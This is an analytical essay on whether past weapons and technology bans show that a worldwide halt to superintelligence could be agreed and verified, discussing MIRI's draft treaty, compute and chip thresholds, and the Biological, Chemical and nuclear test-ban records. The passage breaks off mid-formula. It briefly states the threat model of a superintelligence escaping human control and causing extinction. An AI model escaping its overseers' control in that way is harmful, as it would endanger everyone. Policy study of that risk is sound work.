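# Past technology bans as evidence on whether a worldwide halt to superintelligence could be agreed and kept

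## What a halt would require and what past bans are cited to show

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several AI companies say they aim to build it or something close to it. Some researchers expect that a superintelligence made with present methods would escape human control and cause human extinction. Many of them therefore want a halt, meaning a worldwide, enforced stop to development towards superintelligence until it can be done safely.

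Both advocates and sceptics of a worldwide halt to superintelligence use past bans to argue about whether governments could agree to one and keep to it. States have outlawed biological and chemical weapons, restricted nuclear tests, promised not to spread nuclear weapons and phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists and legislatures have mostly kept human cloning and heritable gene editing out of clinical use. Advocates take these as signs that a halt could work. Sceptics reply that some of the bans were seriously violated, or that the things banned were nothing like AI. How well any of these comparisons holds depends on what a halt would consist of.

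### The draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years. In November 2025 its governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text with commentary. Its case rests on the size of the risk. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

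The treaty text by Scher and colleagues has to turn superintelligence into something an inspector can check. It defines superintelligence as any AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which nobody can safely test for. The text therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. These are proxy limits, meaning caps on something measurable that stands in for the danger. The main one caps the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps.

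Under a second limit, any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard data-centre processor, would have to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university laboratory. The two limits work together. The draft rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, so the largest cluster that may go unmonitored would need the following times, running at full capacity.

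| Training computation | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only | A week to two years |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited | Ten weeks or more |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Two years or more |

Real training runs reach perhaps half the hardware's rated speed, so they take twice as long. Even at that speed, someone with a small hidden cluster could cross the monitoring threshold within a couple of weeks, though crossing the prohibition threshold would take years. The hardware rule therefore helps enforce the prohibition threshold fairly well but does almost nothing to enforce the monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers guesses that need further study.

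The draft's thresholds are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the permitted maximum, and MIRI estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones at anything near that scale.

A cap on computation alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding better training methods. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the signing, which is more than the 10²⁵ mark that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. Scher and colleagues therefore propose to ban some research as well, though they concede that this is controversial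 and normally a bad idea. The restricted areas include more efficient AI chips, training spread over many sites (a way around the cluster rule), and methods that would greatly improve general-purpose systems or cut the computation they need. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and their work would be easier because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

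The United States and China would lead the halt through an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would track chips and run inspections, and either country could veto that body's decisions. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause that China did not join. A pause by the two countries alone might last a couple of years before someone else caught up, so other states would have to join or be stopped.

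The draft sets out escalating measures against outsiders who build anyway. Non-members would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans would come next, then an appeal to the UN Security Council, and finally cyber or military attacks on the facilities. A state that used force would have to explain itself publicly, limit collateral harm and stop once the forbidden work stopped. These measures depend on enough warning, but a state that chose breakout (a dash for the forbidden thing before others can stop it) might need little time because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that scrapping the chips and their supply chain would lengthen that time to a decade or more, but they left the chips alone to preserve the safe uses of AI.

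The halt might last decades. It would end once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and once there were strong controls on misuse and a cautious, jointly monitored project to carry on the work. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages.

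### Three uses of a past ban

People can cite a past ban for three different purposes in this argument, and much of the disagreement comes from citing the same ban for different purposes.

An existence proof uses a past case to show that something of the kind can be done, without claiming that it usually succeeds. One case is enough. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, American and Soviet inspectors kept watch at each other's missile factories. This refutes the claim that rival powers never allow each other's inspectors at their weapons plants, however many other treaties have failed.

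Scher and colleagues mostly use history as a source of mechanisms, and after each article of their draft they name the treaty or law that its mechanism comes from. Taiwan, for example, makes most of the world's AI chips but could hardly sign a treaty as a state alongside China. It is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it accepts nuclear inspections through a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites. A similar arrangement could cover chip factories.

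They write that precedent "demonstrates that the plan can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". They expect it to be effective for reasons specific to AI, chiefly that frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a very concentrated supply chain. Even if each part of the plan has a precedent, the whole may not. In the nuclear case the parts came separately, with the IAEA's statute in 1956, the NPT in 1970 and the first big cut in American and Soviet strategic arsenals in 1991.

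A base rate is the share of comparable past attempts that succeeded. Unlike an existence proof, it bears on whether a halt is likely, but it requires much more evidence. Estimating it means listing the failures as well as the famous successes, deciding which attempts are comparable, and defining success. The NPT shows why defining success is difficult. The Free Beacon column *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues against an AI treaty on the grounds that the NPT began with five recognised nuclear states and four more states have acquired nuclear weapons since. Scher and colleagues count the same four (India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) but add that the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number lower than it might have been. Both readings are fair. Four new nuclear states in over fifty years is a decent result if the aim was to avoid thirty, but if one breakout would be fatal, as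 Scher and colleagues believe of superintelligence, a halt with the same record would have failed.

Past cases also serve as a guide to who would hold out against a halt, over what, and what would persuade them to agree. Used this way, they don't give a probability of success, and even the failures can be useful. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) opens with the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept three. Both governments said they wanted the ban, but they did not reach an agreement on it. Talks on inspection rules for data centres might stall over the same issue.

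### Who cites history, and for what

In an influential December 2022 essay, the AI researcher Katja Grace collected cases of restraint, meaning decisions not to develop or use a technology that someone had a real incentive to pursue. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, cites earlier bans in his case for closing off the path to superintelligence. MIRI's staff do the same in the draft agreement and elsewhere, and also draw a comparison to wartime coalitions.

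Among the sceptics, Mechanize, a firm working to automate jobs with AI, argues that the course of technology is largely determined and that deliberate choices seldom change it. Others object to the nuclear comparison in particular. Gibbons (2026) contends in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison is steering AI policy off course. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian reprint of a Foreign Affairs essay, lists users of the comparison from Elon Musk to the director of the CIA. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, often mentions the IAEA when asked how to regulate AI. The essay objects partly because nuclear material is far easier to track than the ingredients of AI, and partly because the comparison gives too much credit to the nuclear regime, whose successes remain in dispute.

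In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former Pentagon war planner argues that the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international ownership, failed because the country that was ahead would not give up its lead in exchange for a promise. He concludes that America should not freeze its own AI development while China expands, but he favours narrower treaties, such as a ban on letting AI authorise strategic attacks.

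### The calls of 2026 to slow AI

The calls that drew the most attention in 2026 were for less than a halt, and they made little use of past bans. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". In the passage Free Beacon quotes, they request American support for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Developing such tools can be justified without historical precedent.

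Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, followed in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. (If he is right, the threefold yearly gain behind MIRI's thresholds may already be too low.) He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company, citing as precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Next would come coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He ruled out a halt to training or technical progress, and hoped for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

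Amodei apparently looked to arms control for the international step. Falcucci writes in a letter to the Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, that Amodei mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the American and Soviet negotiations that began in 1969. Those talks capped missile launchers but left both arsenals largely in place, so they are a better precedent for pacing AI development than for a ban. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China and prevent it from overtaking the United States.

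In November, Amodei (2026) was blunter, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks safe development is possible. None of these reasons concerns how earlier bans fared. He then outlined legislation that includes speed limits meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

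Sebastian Mallaby, a biographer of Google DeepMind's chief executive, called in Foreign Affairs for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Free Beacon. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause, and backed a bill to ban building more AI computing power in the United States. The bill would bind only one country, so it falls short of a worldwide halt.

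Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI wrote a risk assessment for the US government, interviewed arms-control negotiators and came away pessimistic about treaties. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris called a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to make a deal after an AI accident that kills many people, but says nobody yet has the technology to confirm that China had stopped.

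### Five questions for each case

How much a past ban can tell anyone about a halt depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What did the parties give up? Governments part more easily with a weapon that their generals never much wanted. Under a halt they would give up better general-purpose AI, with its commercial and military value, and the United States would also give up its lead.

2. Who had to agree? A few governments can sometimes settle a matter for everyone. MIRI's plan starts with two, but it fails if a capable third country stays out and nobody can stop it. There is also free riding to consider, where a state enjoys the benefit of others' restraint while not restraining itself.

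3. Could anyone see cheating? This is the problem of verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. Some bans relied on national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, used without entering the other's territory) and some on inspectors. Large data centres are conspicuous. A better training algorithm can fit in a notebook.

4. What happened to cheats? Penalties on paper matter less than what other states did when they caught someone, including when the offender was powerful or a friend.

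5. How much cheating could the ban survive? The ozone layer can recover despite some illegal production, because the damage grows with the quantity released. Scher and colleagues allow for no violations at all, since they think that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could be the end of everyone.

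## The biological and chemical weapons bans

Governments outlawed the use of gas and germs in war long before they outlawed the weapons themselves. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 followed a world war in which gas had killed some 90,000 soldiers, despite an 1899 Hague declaration against gas shells. The protocol prohibited only use, so states could go on developing, making and storing both kinds of weapon, and most of the large powers did. Many states also joined with a reservation that let them retaliate with such weapons if an enemy used them first.

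The Protocol had no inspectors or penalties. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, though both countries had joined. In the Second World War the armies in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not use them in battle, probably more from fear of retaliation than out of respect for the Protocol. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran for much of the 1980s. In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that gas had been used, and the Security Council did little beyond condemning it.

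### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

By the 1960s the United States had laboratories for biological weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland and a production plant in Arkansas. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced these weapons without asking for anything in return. He limited further research to defence and ordered the stocks destroyed. He also promised not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but he kept the chemical arsenal.

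Nixon's public reasons were partly moral. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a 2026 post on the disarmament blog The Trench, quotes him as saying that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". He hoped that the American example would improve relations between nations. He also faced public anger over tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and over the deaths of thousands of sheep near an Army test site in Utah in 1968.

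Inside the government, the military argument probably counted for more. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they are of little use in a battle. Wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict, and an epidemic might spread to the attacker's own side. The United States could already deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons, as Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire. Officials also worried that biological weapons were cheap. If they became normal, poor countries could acquire something approaching the destructive power of a nuclear arsenal, which would leave the United States worse off.

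The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons, and American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread infectious aerosols across very large areas. Still, Nixon gave up a weapon that added little to what he had, and he stood to gain if other countries gave it up too. Unlike the leader in Townhall's account of the Baruch Plan, the United States in 1969 did not wait for a promise from others, but it kept the nuclear weapons that made it safe to act first. No AI company or government has a similar substitute for better general-purpose AI.

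### A ban on purposes, without inspectors

Britain had proposed to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more, and in 1971 the Soviet Union accepted. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It had 165 member countries in 2011, according to a CBW Events report on the 2022 review conference, and now has 189, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026).

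Article I bars members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same ban applies to equipment or means of delivery designed to use them for hostile ends. Article I does not explicitly ban the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol already covered, but in 1996 the members agreed that the convention effectively bans use as well.

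The ban therefore depends on purpose, so its drafters did not have to list forbidden organisms, and the article covers microbes that nobody had imagined in 1972. But an inspector can't see a purpose, because a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the fermenters that grow vaccine strains can also grow weapon strains. MIRI's cap on training computation avoids this difficulty because an inspector can measure computation.

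The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where five members hold vetoes. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it. The convention had no permanent office until 2006. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) describes that office, the Implementation Support Unit, as having three staff, with a fourth post funded only until 2027.

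### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took charge of the convention's official text. Soviet leaders greatly expanded their own germ-weapons work in 1973 and 1974, after signing the convention but before it took effect. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said after he moved to the United States in 1992 that Biopreparat had employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. Estimates for the whole programme, including military and agricultural laboratories, run as high as 60,000 people. Alibek said one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made some 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of war. Outsiders can't check all of his figures, but other defectors' accounts and later visits to the sites support the general scale.

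An accident nearly exposed the programme in its first decade. On 2 April 1979 a military compound in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died over the following weeks. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. Reports from émigrés reached the West within months. In March 1980, during the convention's first review conference, the United States publicly accused Moscow of a possible violation.

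Neither side could settle the matter, because people do catch anthrax from meat and no foreigner could visit the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's White House to give up germ weapons, at first thought the meat story plausible. The United States never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The proof came after the Soviet Union fell. Two pathologists in Sverdlovsk had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and the samples showed that victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson and his colleagues went to the city in 1992 and 1993 and mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip that ran up to four kilometres downwind of the compound, and sheep and cows had died along the same line much further out. The team estimated that anywhere from a few milligrams to nearly a gram of spores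 may have escaped. This large violation had been visible from outside only because a tiny fraction of the spores it produced blew across a city.

Insiders exposed the rest of the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, sixteen years after the expansion began. The British and American governments took his account to Mikhail Gorbachev privately to avoid weakening him, and in January 1991 their experts toured several sites. They saw fermenters and test chambers far larger than the stated purposes required, but their hosts denied everything. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. He also said in an interview that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths.

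Alibek's account suggests that the programme lasted so long because he and his colleagues at Biopreparat assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, Nixon's renunciation had not reassured them, and Alibek changed his mind only after he toured the abandoned American plants in December 1991.

Russia faced almost no consequences for the violation. In September 1992 it agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but these stopped within a few years, and foreigners never got into Russia's main military laboratories. In recent years the US State Department has assessed that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

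Scher and colleagues propose using interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to detect forbidden AI research. The Soviet case shows that insiders eventually talk, but also that a police state can keep tens of thousands of them quiet for about 15 years.

### The inspection protocol that failed in 2001

After these revelations the members tried to add inspections. A group of experts examined the possible methods, and in 1994 a special conference met to consider its findings. A paper from the BWC Special Conference (1994) records general support for going further, but also questions the experts had left open, including which agents to cover and in what quantities. Negotiations started the next year. By 1997 the negotiating body, the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), was still disputing much of the protocol's text, including the word "verification" in its name and the deadline for a first declaration.

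In the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise of more than 200 pages. Members would declare their most relevant laboratories and plants. Officials from a new organisation would visit some of these at random and could investigate suspected violations. On 25 July the American delegation rejected the text and said that no amendment could make it acceptable. The group worked by consensus and the others would not go on without the United States, so the talks ended.

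The Americans argued that inspections would not catch cheats, because a weapons laboratory can be small, look like any other and be sterilised before visitors arrive. They also argued that inspections would expose honest countries' secrets. American drug companies had grown wary of foreign inspectors, particularly after a Russian team toured Pfizer plants in 1994 under the agreement with Moscow. The government had secrets too. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had copied a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small production plant, both in the name of defence.

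European governments thought that an imperfect protocol was better than none. Visits can be useful even if they find no weapons, because a cheat who expects them has to hide more and employ fewer people. That seems right for a programme as large as Biopreparat, which would have had trouble explaining 40 sites. The argument is much weaker for a small laboratory, which could still produce a dangerous amount, since the spores released at Sverdlovsk weighed less than a gram. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their AI treaty, and the 2001 talks suggest that this drawback alone can keep otherwise willing countries from reaching an agreement.

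### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, forbids the development, possession and use of chemical weapons and requires members to destroy what they have. A permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), checks that they do. The chemical industry helped work out the inspection rules, while the drug companies mostly resisted the protocol for biological weapons.

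| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1975 | 1997 |
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |
| Declarations | Yearly reports, which many members don't send | Compulsory, for stocks and for relevant industry |
| Routine inspections | None | Yes |
| Inspections on demand | None | Yes, but no member has asked for one |
| Stocks destroyed under inspectors' eyes | None | 72,304 tonnes |

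Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons, their former weapons plants, and civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals into three lists by danger and sets quantities above which factories must report and accept inspection. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the most dangerous list, which includes sarin, and only for permitted work such as medical research. Inspectors routinely visit declared sites.

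Undeclared sites are subject to challenge inspections, which any member can demand at any place in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The demand lapses only if three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment or limit access to some rooms, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The United States weakened the rule in 1998 by passing a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

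No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An accuser would have to reveal its intelligence, and if the inspectors found nothing, the suspect would look innocent. Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections among their methods for finding hidden AI chips. The convention shows that states will agree to such inspections, but it gives no evidence about how they would work.

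The destruction of declared stocks went better. Eight countries declared stocks, and the largest were Russia's, at about 40,000 tonnes, and the United States', at almost 28,000. Both countries missed the original deadline of 2007 and the extended deadline of 2012, largely because burning or neutralising nerve agent safely is slow and expensive and local people objected. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, and the OPCW verified the destruction of every declared tonne. Chemical weapons had been in armies' plans for most of the twentieth century so, compared with the 1969 renunciation, their destruction is better evidence that states will give up something their generals once wanted. But by the 1990s Russia and the United States regarded their ageing stocks mainly as a hazard.

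### Syria and Novichok

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed at least hundreds of people, and over 1,400 by the American count. The United States was threatening air strikes against President Bashar al-Assad's government, and Russia brokered the deal for Syria to join. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships carried away in 2014 for destruction.

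Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. Sarin killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government. Russia then used its veto to end the investigators' mandate. The OPCW's members voted in 2018 to let the organisation name culprits itself, and its team later held the Syrian air force responsible for a chlorine attack that killed 43 people at Douma. The United States fired cruise missiles at an air base in 2017 and, with Britain and France, struck further sites in 2018. In 2021 Syria lost its vote in the OPCW. None of these penalties made Assad give up what he had hidden. After his fall in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors look for what was left of the programme, and the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to check.

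Russia never declared the Novichok nerve agents, which were missing from the treaty's lists. Soviet chemists developed them in the last decades of the Cold War, and one of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, told the press about the programme in 1992. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. He survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after exposure to the poison in a discarded bottle. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and over 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian diplomats in total. A similar agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies responsibility for both attacks.

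The Chemical Weapons Convention banned Novichok agents as weapons even before it listed them, because it bans any toxic chemical held to poison people. But routine inspections are based on the convention's lists of chemicals, and members added the Novichok family only in 2019. A cap on training computation has the same weakness, because a developer with a more efficient method could stay under it and still build a system the cap was meant to prevent.

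### Rare weapons and a huge secret programme

People who think the bans succeeded point to how few states have these weapons now. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) accepts that the biological convention lacks institutions and formal verification. But germ weapons did not spread the way many commentators had feared, which the paper considers an underlying success and credits in major part to the convention. No government admits to having biological or chemical weapons. Soviet leaders disguised their germ weapons laboratories as drug companies, and Assad denied using sarin to the end. Nuclear powers, by contrast, parade their missiles. Shame has practical effects, since an army that has to hide a weapon can't train openly with it and may have trouble recruiting scientists.

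The case against the ban's effectiveness starts with Biopreparat, the Soviet germ-weapons programme. It was the largest in history, and it grew up after the ban, which the Soviet Union had helped to write, and lasted for nearly two decades. The convention did not detect or stop it, and no member punished it. Germ weapons may also be rare for another reason. Nixon's advisers thought they were poor weapons, and if most generals agreed, most countries would have gone without them even if there had been no ban.

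Both accounts fit the facts, because they concern different states. The bans seem to have worked on countries that were only mildly tempted, and gave them a reason to stop considering the weapons. They did not hold back a great power that badly wanted the weapons and distrusted its rival. The second kind of state matters most for a halt to superintelligence, since the countries nearest to building it also have the strongest reasons to continue. The consequences of failure differ too. The Soviet Union never used its germ weapons in war, and American nuclear forces gave it a reason not to. Scher and colleagues expect no such second line of defence against a superintelligence.

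### Verification talks in 2026

At a 2022 conference, the BWC's members agreed to discuss verification again. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, said this ended "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to a UN transcript. The conference created a working group, which has made slow progress. The group failed to agree on a report in December 2025, and that same month Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, according to The Trench. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) says a session in February 2026 made "modest progress".

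Under the 2025 draft report, the members would set up a further group to develop verification measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", and to consider whether a dedicated agency should run them, but the report would not itself create any inspections. The group would report to the 2032 review conference unless the members called a special one earlier, so inspection rules might not come up for decision until sixty years after the convention opened for signature. The draft would also enlarge the support unit to seven people.

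Even this modest plan is in doubt. The working group decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have both objected in recent sessions. Members also disagree about export controls. Countries that buy biological equipment want to be able to challenge refusals to sell, while exporters want to keep the final decision. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also describes this issue as deeply contested. Talks progressed in August 2026 on what the future verification group should discuss. A UN transcript records a compromise that uses the categories of Article I: prohibited activities, agents and their quantities, and equipment and means of delivery.

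By the end of August the members had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Any member could still withdraw its agreement if the whole report failed. Only five working days remained, from 7 to 11 December 2026, and Bencini warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding". Some delegates had begun to wonder whether the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be a better place to work on investigations.

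In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), at the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected. He and other analysts suggested ways AI might help, such as sorting through the yearly reports that members send about their laboratories and vaccine plants.

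The details never came. At an American event in Geneva that December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed possible uses, including filling in those yearly reports, flagging worrying research, watching supply chains and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. The Trench, whose author has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, reported finding no working paper or fact sheet behind the proposal and criticized the speakers for avoiding an audience member's questions about how anyone would check the AI itself. Such software might help inspectors decide where to look, but the convention has no inspectors. When the members returned to the draft report in August 2026, the American delegation raised questions about whether verification measures should be legally binding.

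## The nuclear test bans

A ban on nuclear tests is easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons, because instruments on another continent can often detect a nuclear explosion, while an inspector can't see the purpose that the biological weapons ban depends on. The four steps that governments took against testing between 1958 and 1996 limited one stage in developing nuclear weapons, not the number a state could own, which is why Scher and colleagues cite one of them as a precedent for their cap on training computation.

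### Why designers need tests

A simple atomic bomb can work the first time. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested the design. A hydrogen bomb is much harder to get right, because a small fission bomb has to compress and ignite a second stage. If the fission bomb is slightly too weak, the second stage may not go off. Designers who trim weight so that a missile can carry several warheads have little margin for error. Before computers were powerful enough to simulate the explosion, designers could check a design only by exploding it.

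Advocates of a ban therefore expected that states without a hydrogen bomb would struggle to get one, and that states with one would not trust radically new designs. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study by a committee of American experts, supports the first expectation. The committee found that a state with little experience might hide a few small tests, but that these tests would not let it master anything more advanced than it could have deployed without testing.

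The public worried more about fallout. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and a few years later scientists found radioactive strontium in children's teeth.

### The moratorium and the treaty of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a complete ban in Geneva in October 1958 and stopped testing at about the same time. No treaty required them to stop, and nobody inspected for violations. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb in February 1960. By then President Eisenhower had declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first.

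The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, almost immediately after announcing that it would. It set off more than 50 devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded, at around 50 megatons. It must have been preparing while the talks went on. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but did not begin a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962. An AI pause that relied on promises and left data centres and research teams intact would give the same advantage to whoever prepared best for its end.

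The talks repeatedly stalled over underground tests. After the dispute over the number of inspections in early 1963, the two sides left them out of that summer's agreement because, as Scher and colleagues note, such tests were hard to detect. The resulting Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. The treaty needed no inspectors because aircraft and ground stations could collect fallout far from a test.

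By the usual tallies, states set off roughly 460 nuclear explosions above ground or under water before August 1963, and perhaps 120 underground, nearly all of the underground ones by the United States. After that they set off about 70 in the atmosphere and about 1,400 underground. None of the atmospheric tests after August 1963 were by the treaty's three original parties, since France and China, which had refused to sign, conducted all 70.

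The treaty greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed weapons development. Both superpowers conducted more tests per year after 1963 than before. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, President Kennedy had promised them an ambitious programme of underground tests. Designers used such tests to shrink warheads until one missile could carry several, to develop neutron weapons (which kill more by radiation than by blast) and to make accidental explosions less likely.

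### The 150-kiloton cap

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1974. A Russian account, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), says negotiators wrote it in about three weeks and had it printed with the limit on explosive power left blank. The Soviet weapons and defence ministries wanted a yearly allowance for large explosions, including one or two above a megaton and three or four of 500 kilotons. Nixon and Brezhnev instead agreed fairly quickly on a flat limit of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

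The cap did restrict testing. *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House text at the Ford Presidential Library, says that both countries had conducted many tests above 150 kilotons in the previous decade. A companion treaty in 1976 put the same cap on "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which Soviet engineers used for jobs such as digging reservoirs. Weapons and peaceful devices have essentially the same technology, according to the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty*, so without the companion treaty either side could have presented a larger weapons test as a peaceful explosion.

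The cap allowed smaller tests, and designers used them to develop larger weapons. In the 1980s American designers developed the W88, a warhead of about 475 kilotons for submarine-launched missiles, which they could not legally test at full power. They exploded reduced-yield versions and calculated how the full-yield warhead would perform.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify the Threshold Test Ban Treaty until 1990, although each announced in 1976 that it would observe the treaty's limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan years amid arguments about Soviet cheating. Much of the disagreement was about how to interpret seismograms.

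### How to measure a bomb from another continent

An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, as an earthquake does. Seismologists take the logarithm of the waves' amplitude, correct for distance, and get a magnitude, so one extra unit means waves ten times as large. For a nuclear explosion the magnitude depends on the yield in kilotons:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

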